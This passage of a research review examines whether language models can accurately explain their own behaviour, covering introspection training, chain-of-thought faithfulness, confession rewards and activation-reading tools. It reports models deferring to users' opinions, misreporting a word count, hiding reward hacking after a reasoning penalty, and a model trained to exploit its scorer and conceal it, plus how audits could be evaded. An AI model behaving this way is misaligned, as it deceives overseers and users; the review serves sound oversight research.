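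The models also could not report what triggered their behaviour. When the researchers trained an adapter to name the three-digit code, it got none of 100 right in any of the five models they tried. They suggest that a model can name its topic by partly triggering the behaviour, whereas finding the code means working backwards from a mechanism that only recognises it. This would be a serious gap for the hospital's model, because "I tend to agree" is much less useful to a doctor than "I agree when you state an opinion first".

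### When the correct answers go out of date

Training a model to explain itself changes the model, which can make its training labels false. Suppose the model initially answers A when a question includes a hint and B when it doesn't, so it is trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer. Halfway through training, it may have started to answer B in both cases. The training would then be teaching it to describe its earlier behavior.

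Li and colleagues kept the labels accurate by training only a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. Training makes the copy slightly different from the model it explains, and they acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense. If a hospital deployed the trained copy as its chatbot, the explanations would describe the original model, which might diagnose some patients differently. The alternatives they list are to produce new labels throughout training, to update them occasionally, or to keep the old ones and hope that the model's behaviour doesn't change too much.

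Using the old labels turned out to work better than one might expect. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour:

loss = −log P(old explanation | question) + λ × (change in behaviour)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty on changes. The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, so on some new questions the correct explanation differed between the original model and the trained one. In those cases, the trained model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time on questions with hints, 82 per cent on judgements of people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63 per cent on refusals of requests, even though none of its training labels were based on that behaviour. Without the penalty, the trained model's explanations fitted the original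 model's behaviour better than its own.

Guo and colleagues also patched activations in the trained model and measured the effect on its answers and explanations. Patches that changed one tended to change the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation came to depend on some of the processing that produced the answer, as it must in a reflective model. Guo and colleagues think the method works as long as the old labels still agree often enough with the model's current behaviour, though their tests of different training speeds don't fully fit this account. All of these labels concerned the effect of some part of the input, and nobody has shown that old labels work as well for descriptions of features, whose meaning may shift as the weights change.

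### When the questions are too easy

An explainer can also learn to give correct answers without using any information about the target model. In Li's example, the prompt is "Paris is the capital of". Anyone can guess that "Paris" affects the output more than "the" does, so an explainer that gives this answer may be relying only on how sentences usually work.

Li and colleagues' patching task included about as many patches that changed the output as ones that didn't, but the result could often be guessed from where the patch was made. When they patched the last token of the subject, such as "Paris", in Llama's first eight layers, the output changed in 449 of 478 test cases. When they patched the words of the relation, such as "is the capital of", in the last eight layers, it changed in 22 of 370. By these counts, always guessing the more common result for each part of the prompt and group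 of layers would be right about 82 per cent of the time. Withholding the activations therefore lowered Llama's score for predicting whether its output would change only from 77.5 to 73.9.

A better test would focus on cases where the obvious guess is wrong. For the doctor's model, these would be notes in which a remark that looks influential has no effect, or a detail that looks trivial decides the diagnosis. Researchers can find such cases only by running the model many times, and may have to look for new ones as training changes the model.

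### When the correct answers are wrong

The feature labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website, and most were written by another language model. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that an automatic judge had rated as completely wrong. They attributed about 44 per cent of these failures to poor labels, 11 per cent to the judge, 18 per cent to features active too rarely to describe well, and only 27 per cent to the explainer's own mistakes. In one case, the label mentioned algorithmic processes, while the explainer correctly described phrases that compare or contrast ideas.

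The explainer's descriptions predicted the activations of held-out features slightly better than the official labels (45.1 versus 43.3). A model can outperform the labels it was trained on when their mistakes are scattered, because it learns what most of the examples have in common.

An explainer trained on these labels will also learn any consistent mistake in them. The labels describe which texts activate a feature, but they don't show that the model uses the feature to produce its answer. The explainer could truthfully tell the doctor that a feature for "user's opinion" was active, and the doctor would probably take this to mean that the remark had influenced the diagnosis. The two usual scores wouldn't expose this problem. One compares explanations with the official labels, and the other uses a model trained on Neuronpedia's labels to predict activations.

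## Can a model be trained to say what caused its behaviour?

Researchers can also train a model to explain its behaviour without labelling its activations. They rerun the model on changed inputs, for example with "I suspect reflux" deleted, and use the results as the correct answers when training its explanations. Unlike feature labels, these results show what affected the output, but the model can only learn about causes that someone thought to vary.

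### Reporting hidden preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences without describing them, then asked the models what they preferred. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. His two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as natural light and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight, w, between −100 and 100. If a₁ to a₅ are an option's values for the five attributes on a common scale, Macbeth took the option with the higher score:

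score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Suppose only two attributes mattered, with a weight of 60 for light and −40 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 54 − 32 = 22. A second flat, with values of 0.5 and 0.1, scores 30 − 4 = 26, so Macbeth chooses the second flat, even though it is darker and has lower ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights. They then gave the models new choices and calculated which weights best explained the models' decisions. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

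| Correlation between the weights a model reported and the weights it used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, after learning from choices alone | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

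The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, gave reports that hardly correlated with them (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the result in the first row. For the second row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The best correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, in the study by Morris and colleagues.

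The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The improvement shows that the training helped with more than the planted preferences. But here a model could use general knowledge about Jean Valjean both to choose a cereal and to guess the weights. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether another model, trained on the same reports, would have done as well.

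The results also don't show whether the models were introspecting. GPT-4o may have stored a fact from its training on Macbeth's choices, such as that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which it can recall without making a decision. Or it may start comparing the two flats as it reads the question and report on that process. The prompt encouraged the second process because it instructed the model to make a decision but state only the weights. Both processes could produce the same correlations. Researchers could try to tell them apart by altering the model's activations so that one attribute counted for more in a single decision, then checking whether the report changed too.

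This matters to the doctor because a model with stored knowledge could truthfully report that it gives a lot of weight to doctors' suggestions in general, but might not be able to report correctly whether it did so for this patient.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* deals with individual answers. Hase and Potts train a model's written reasoning in five steps:

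1. They add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and keep the version without the hint as the counterfactual.
2. They run the model on both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts its answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
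4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its own reasoning, for example to state that the hint changed its answer. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, for up to six rounds.

In outline, the last step reduces

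loss = −R × log P(faithful reasoning and answer | question) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − P(unfaithful reasoning and answer | question))

R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer. A model can't do well by blaming the hint every time, because the simulator would then predict changes that don't happen. The researchers therefore score both kinds of error together:

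score = √(share of real influences detected × share of harmless hints recognised as harmless)

With GPT-OSS-120B and the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based, the simulator detected 12 per cent of the real influences before training and 87 per cent afterwards, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases. Across four datasets, the score rose by 31 to 48 points. Instructions alone worked much less well. Even with the best prompt, a large Qwen model scored 25 points below the trained version.

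In one test question, the user asks whether it was wrong of a woman to eat the doughnut her husband had been saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted this opinion but argued that eating the doughnut was a minor matter, and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that it would normally answer yes and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The method rewards a model for admitting that it follows the user's opinion, not for following it less.

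A doctor would learn a lot from such an admission. But this reasoning comes before the answer, so the training may have changed how the model reaches its answer as well as how it describes the process. The model may now form its own view, write that it will defer to the user, and then follow what it has written. Its account would be true, but this wouldn't show that it could explain an answer it had already given.

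The training also helped little with hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 per cent on hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent on hints against one. If the doctor writes "I don't think it's her heart" instead of "I suspect reflux", a model with this training could easily fail to mention that the remark influenced its answer.

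Hase and Potts separately tried questions without hints. Another model wrote related questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least", and the researchers kept those on which the simulator would have expected a different answer. Training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning becoming more informative. They also found no transfer between hints and these more general questions, so success with hints doesn't show that a model can explain its answers in general.

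### Finding causes that nobody planted

When researchers plant a hint, they have one obvious cause to test, but a real patient's note contains dozens of details that might affect a diagnosis, and most changes to it will have no effect or an unsurprising one. *Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes a system called CHIVE that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searches for its cause.

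CHIVE first runs the target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 replies to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and picks out something unexpected. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code:

floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the result is a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies.

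The investigating model then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new replies and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. When it renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. With "upper" and "lower", the error appeared in about 57 per cent. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. Finally, a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation, in this case that Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

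The researchers who used CHIVE to compare inspection tools also built two kinds of training example from these investigations. In the first, the model sees its own conversation and answers yes or no to whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. In the second, the model answers "Why did you do that?" with a report that lists the causes, the experiments that support them and the explanations that failed.

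The yes-or-no answers come directly from measurements. The open explanations are less certain, because the investigator may have missed a cause or misinterpreted an experiment. The researchers don't treat these explanations as established facts.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Claude Opus. To check that any improvement didn't just come from copying a stronger model, they also had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself and trained it on the results.

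### From surprising behaviour to hints

After this training, the researchers tested both models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. In one test, a user asked whether someone in a Reddit story had behaved badly and gave an opinion, as the doctor does. The other test used quiz questions with a suggested answer. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, but the hint had changed the answer in only half of the cases. The researchers asked each model whether removing the hint would change its answer. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8, which could only read the conversation.

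In each cell, the first percentage is how often the model correctly said that the hint had mattered, and the second is how often it said so incorrectly.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, quiz | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
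| Qwen3.5-397B, quiz | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that the hint had mattered, but in the study by Li and colleagues, it almost always implied before training that the hint hadn't mattered. So its answer before training seems to depend more on how researchers ask than on what the hint did.

Training clearly helped. On users' opinions, the small model's overall accuracy rose from 50 to about 86 per cent, higher than Opus's 77 or 78. The large model could distinguish the cases better than would be expected from these figures, but it still answered "yes" far too rarely. Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on a different source of conversations, and nearly matched Opus.

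The doctor would have to suspect the remark already to ask whether removing it would change the answer, and could then run the model again on the note without it. The answer to an open question, such as "Why reflux?", could reveal a cause the doctor had never considered.

Results on open questions were much weaker. The researchers asked the models why they had given their answers and checked whether the explanations cited the hint only when it had mattered. The large model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, against 0.64 for Opus, but the small model didn't improve. On users' opinions, the trained large model cited the opinion in 61 per cent of the cases where it had mattered and in 31 per cent of those where it hadn't. If the two kinds of case are equally common, then

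chance that the opinion mattered, given that the model cites it = 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.31) = 66 per cent

This is progress, since neither model cited the opinion more than 1 per cent of the time before training. But a doctor who read "I gave weight to your suggestion" would still be misled about one time in three. The small model did worse. It cited the opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82 per cent of those where it hadn't, so it had learned to mention the user without recognising when the user had influenced its answer.

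The researchers also gave the trained models' explanations to five other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped predictors, but in most of their questions, models classified cases with a few listed details, and those answers are easier to explain than an odd mistake in a long conversation.

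### Why a model may have no advantage in predicting itself

The researchers tested for privileged access and found that neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could. For each target, both models trained on the same 23,944 claims, and all the trained models matched or came close to Opus, which only read the conversations. The training seems to have taught the models how a particular model tends to behave, which another model can learn too.

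This agrees with Binder and colleagues' result for hints but conflicts with Li and colleagues' revised result, in which Llama had an advantage in explaining itself. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that such advantages may be fragile, and that a model must learn the target's general habits before any private information can improve its predictions. Those habits are simple when every question contains a hint, but ordinary conversations vary so much that 23,944 examples may not be enough to learn them.

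The form of the question may also matter. Li and colleagues' models had to say what the answer would be without the hint, while the models in the other two studies only had to say whether their behaviour would change. A model may be able to work out its own answer to a multiple-choice question in a single forward pass, which would help when it has to name that answer. It can't work out a page of code that way, let alone estimate how often a mistake would appear in 30 replies. Researchers could test this by scoring Li and colleagues' models only on whether the answer changes. If their advantage disappeared, it would have come from predicting the answer without the hint rather than from detecting the hint's influence.

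A model without privileged access may still be useful to the doctor if its explanations are accurate. The researchers also reduced the problem of outdated labels by training a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for changing its ordinary replies. This kept its behaviour almost the same but didn't make its predictions more accurate. A company could therefore add such training to a finished medical chatbot with little risk of changing the diagnoses it was supposed to explain.

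### Rewarding a model for confessing

In all these studies, researchers have a measured or planted cause to compare with the model's account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that can work without a known cause. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about.

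During training, a separate reward model scores only this confession, for honesty. The confession has no effect on the reward for the main answer:

main reward = score for the answer

confession reward = score for the honesty of the report

A model that has cheated can earn one reward for cheating and another for admitting it. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line on which people can turn themselves in and keep the money.

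In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, labelled its 11-word opening sentence "(12)". Its reasoning shows that it had decided to approximate. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI calls this the rate of "false negatives". It is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, 4.4 per cent would mean that it had failed to report 22 per cent of its violations.

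OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed in nearly 100 per cent of cases where it had broken instructions. The proposed explanation is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge.

That may not last as models improve. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model could learn which false statements will pass. A judge may find it as hard to check the statement "this is fine" as to check the original answer. The weak-judge experiment is some evidence against this concern, but it was small and used a 2025 model.

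Another difference is that a confession reports whether the model followed its instructions, whereas the doctor wants to know what caused its answer. To find the error in the letter, the model only had to count the words, which another model could also have done. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake. A model that didn't recognise that "I suspect reflux" had affected its answer would likewise have nothing to confess, and a judge that read only the conversation couldn't correct it. Researchers would still need to run the note without the remark to see whether the answer changed.

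### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for taking a shortcut and loses 0.6 points if it mentions doing so. It then receives 0.4 points for a shortcut it mentions, 1 point for one it doesn't, and 0 for an honest attempt that fails. Training with these rewards would favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

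Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words connected with hacking, fell by 61 per cent during training. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, say from 100 to 126, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

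In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, though the evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any released model. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Hase and Potts also train the chain of thought, but they reward the model for reporting a hint's influence accurately, whether or not it should have followed the hint. OpenAI keeps the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the answer. Neither method penalises a model for an unflattering admission. If a company penalised its medical chatbot for writing "I followed the doctor's suggestion", the chatbot would probably write that less often, even if it kept following suggestions.

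## Do tools that turn activations into sentences count as inspection or self-report?

Inspecting a model's activations is one way to check its explanation of an answer, but activations are unlabelled numbers. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn them into sentences by feeding them to a language model that describes them. This explainer model is often a copy of the model being studied, so it isn't obvious whether its description is a measurement of that model or a self-report.

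### Asking a model to summarise an activation

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) had a chatbot summarise its own activations as if they were a message. They ran the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on a text and copied the activations at one layer and position. They then gave the same model a prompt asking for a summary of a message, with a placeholder where the message should be. At the third layer, they replaced the placeholder's activations with the copied ones, and the model summarised them without any extra training.

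Once a language model starts a sentence, it tends to fill in the rest from general knowledge. If the activations represent Mount Everest, the summary might add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction. The researchers therefore scored each word:

relevance = P(word | prompt with the activations) − P(word | prompt without them)

Both probabilities take into account the words already written. A score near zero means the model would probably have written the word anyway.

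In one test, the model read a series of actions from a text-based game, and SelfIE had to choose between two possible states of an object, such as open or closed. It was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a probe trained on 100 examples. The researchers took this as evidence that the summaries were faithful to the activations, but anyone who had read about the actions could also have worked out the answer.

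### Training an explainer to answer questions

In December 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, which are explainers trained to answer any question about a set of activations. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target, and its training includes three kinds of example. In the first, the target has an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the target will behave. Another model that can read the instruction supplies the correct answers. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive. In the third, it predicts the words before or after the position the activations came from, which requires no labelling.

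The researchers tested the oracles on a model trained to play Taboo, in which it gives clues to a secret word but never states it. They took its activations at the marker that opens its reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks that involved uncovering what fine-tuning had put into a model.

The researchers warn that an oracle may infer things that the target has not. For example, a target's activations may represent several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion from those facts and report that the target believes the user is Irish. The report would be wrong about the target even though the user is Irish.

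### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle's question can also suggest an answer, and its training is limited to questions whose answers researchers know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided both problems by scoring a description according to how well another model could rebuild the activation from it. They left the target unchanged and trained two copies of it, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. The training works like this:

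1. The researchers cut off passages at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and describes what a language model would probably be thinking about there.
2. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's description when it receives the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation when it receives the description.
3. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions of further activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from the text alone.
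4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, then in outline

verbalizer's reward = −(squared distance between h and ĥ)

Nothing in this reward requires the text to be true or even readable. The researchers rely on the first two steps, and on a penalty for drifting away from the style learned there, to keep the descriptions in ordinary English. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

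FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to have developed a secret code.

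Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit faults in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. One of its odd habits was putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor that had an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other inspection tools.

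### An English message and a Russian reply

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka.

The descriptions suggested that the model replied in Russian because it was treating Russian as the user's real first language. The word "vodka" in the prompt was probably not the cause. Russian appeared in the descriptions at positions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

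They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. An autoencoder that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They later found training data of this kind, which supports their explanation, but proving that the data caused the problem would require retraining the model without it. The descriptions contained the model's apparent assumption about the user but no mention of faulty data, so the researchers had to work out where that assumption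 might have come from.

### Why the model answered 491

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that result when writing its answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

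They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features contribute to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, before it used the tool. The model's answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own. The graph confirmed where the answer came from, but it did not show what the model "thought" about deceiving anyone.

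In both cases, the autoencoder provided a hypothesis and the researchers tested it by other means. But they may not have needed an autoencoder to form these hypotheses. *Would this change your answer?* gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Both models named the cause of the 491 answer first in all ten attempts. For the language switch, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten attempts.

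### Does the explainer only recover the input?

Before these two tools appeared, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, questioned the tests used for earlier explainers. These tests asked about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama, a trained explainer that read the target's activations was right 64 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38 per cent for an untrained method similar to SelfIE. The same model also scored 64 per cent when given only the original text and the question.

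They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary chatbot answer the questions from this imperfect copy. The chatbot again averaged about 64 per cent. An explainer could therefore succeed on these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge, without revealing any information the target model had added.

Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether explainers can report what only the target knows. They trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented nationalities and favourite foods. The explainers got every question about these people wrong. In a further test, an explainer that had also learned the biographies still scored zero. A simple probe on the same activations was right 25 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing, so the activations held at least some of the information the explainers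 failed to report.

The Taboo result partly answers this criticism. The secret word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had learned to read activations from the original model, before anyone taught that model the word. So the oracle could not have got the word from the prompt or its own memory. The autoencoder's success in the auditing test is less clear evidence, because its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the documents behind the hidden motive. Some of what it wrote could have come from that knowledge instead of the activation it was describing.

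### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

The Opus 4.6 autoencoder wrongly described a poem about a rabbit as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Such errors are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64 per cent of this autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about names and 24 per cent about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several positions.

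Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but a claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check, and rebuilding the activation accurately doesn't show that the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description only has to identify an activation, not correctly state what it does. In the doctor's case, the verbalizer might write, "The doctor suspects reflux, and the model is following this suggestion." If it wrote "ignoring" instead of "following", the reconstructor might rebuild the activation almost as well, because most of the useful information is in the first half of the sentence. The changed word would affect the score only by changing the rebuilt numbers.

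Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that some words in the descriptions correspond to states that affect the output. At the end of a poem's first line, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence, but point out that it comes from intervening in the model, not from the reconstruction score.

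The Alignment Forum post tested how accurate descriptions must be to get a good score. The researchers trained an autoencoder for a small Qwen model, but asked Claude to write false descriptions for the first stage of training.

| Descriptions used at the start | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false ones | 0.68 | 0.7% |

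Even when Claude wrote false descriptions, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. The normal autoencoder also became less truthful as reconstruction training improved its score, with the share of its claims that were plausible falling from 21 per cent. These figures come from a small model and a small training set. The Opus autoencoder was far more accurate, but its FVE was only 0.61, which also shows that a higher score doesn't mean truer descriptions.

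Training can remove some false content. When the researchers ended every initial description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. Because the sentence was the same in every description, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. Training may not remove a falsehood that varies with the text, since it can help the reconstructor do this.

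### Comparing the tools with reading the transcript

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* tested whether activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders help someone predict a model's behaviour. Three of its four authors had worked on natural language autoencoders, and the fourth, Adam Karvonen, had worked on activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

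They used 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B from CHIVE, the system that searches for the causes of surprising behaviour by editing prompts. Another model read the conversation, could use one of the tools up to five times, and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change Gemma's behaviour. The score is the probability that it rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

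| What the predictor used | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. More tool calls didn't help Opus, and the result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target.

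The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma's activations encoded MiniLM's limitation, so Opus correctly became more confident that the added requirement would make no difference.

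In another case, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" on the streaming site Twitch, although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Opus had predicted correctly when it saw only the conversation.

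A more general problem is that the descriptions rarely connect a cause with its effect. They usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that affected it, but presented them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. For the doctor's note, such a tool might report "user suspects reflux" and "diagnosis of reflux", which the doctor already knows, without indicating whether the suspicion led to the diagnosis.

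The test covered only behaviour whose cause was somewhere in the prompt, so the tools had little to add. They have done better when fine-tuning has taught the model something that the conversation doesn't reveal, such as a secret word. The researchers also excluded activation patching and other interventions, because using them is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. The comparison is therefore evidence against reading activations to explain ordinary answers, but it didn't test inspection in general.

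### Training a model against its explainer

If a company can read signs of bad intentions in a model's activations, it may be tempted to train the model until those signs disappear. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on natural language autoencoders, warns that rewarding harmless-looking descriptions would encourage a model to produce activations that the tool describes as harmless, which would make audits less useful. The model could earn the reward by losing the bad intention or by representing it in a way the tool misses. The second kind of effect occurred when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts less often but kept taking them.

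Chen, Vondrick and Mao had already tried this kind of training with SelfIE. They scored the descriptions of a layer's activations and adjusted the layer to avoid activations with harmful descriptions. They report that removing harmful knowledge cut the success rate of one kind of attack on the model's safeguards by about 85 per cent. The model's behaviour changed along with its descriptions, but the harmful knowledge could have survived in a form that neither the attack nor SelfIE revealed. Researchers would need a second method, not used in the training, to check for this.

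### Who is speaking, and from what evidence?

When a model explains its own answer, it can use the conversation and some of its earlier activations. The explainers in these tools receive much less information.

| Method | Who writes the words | What they are based on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "Why reflux?" | The model that gave the diagnosis | The conversation and any earlier activations it can use |
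| SelfIE | The same model in a separate run | Activations from one position |
| Activation oracle | A trained explainer, usually a copy | Selected activations and a question |
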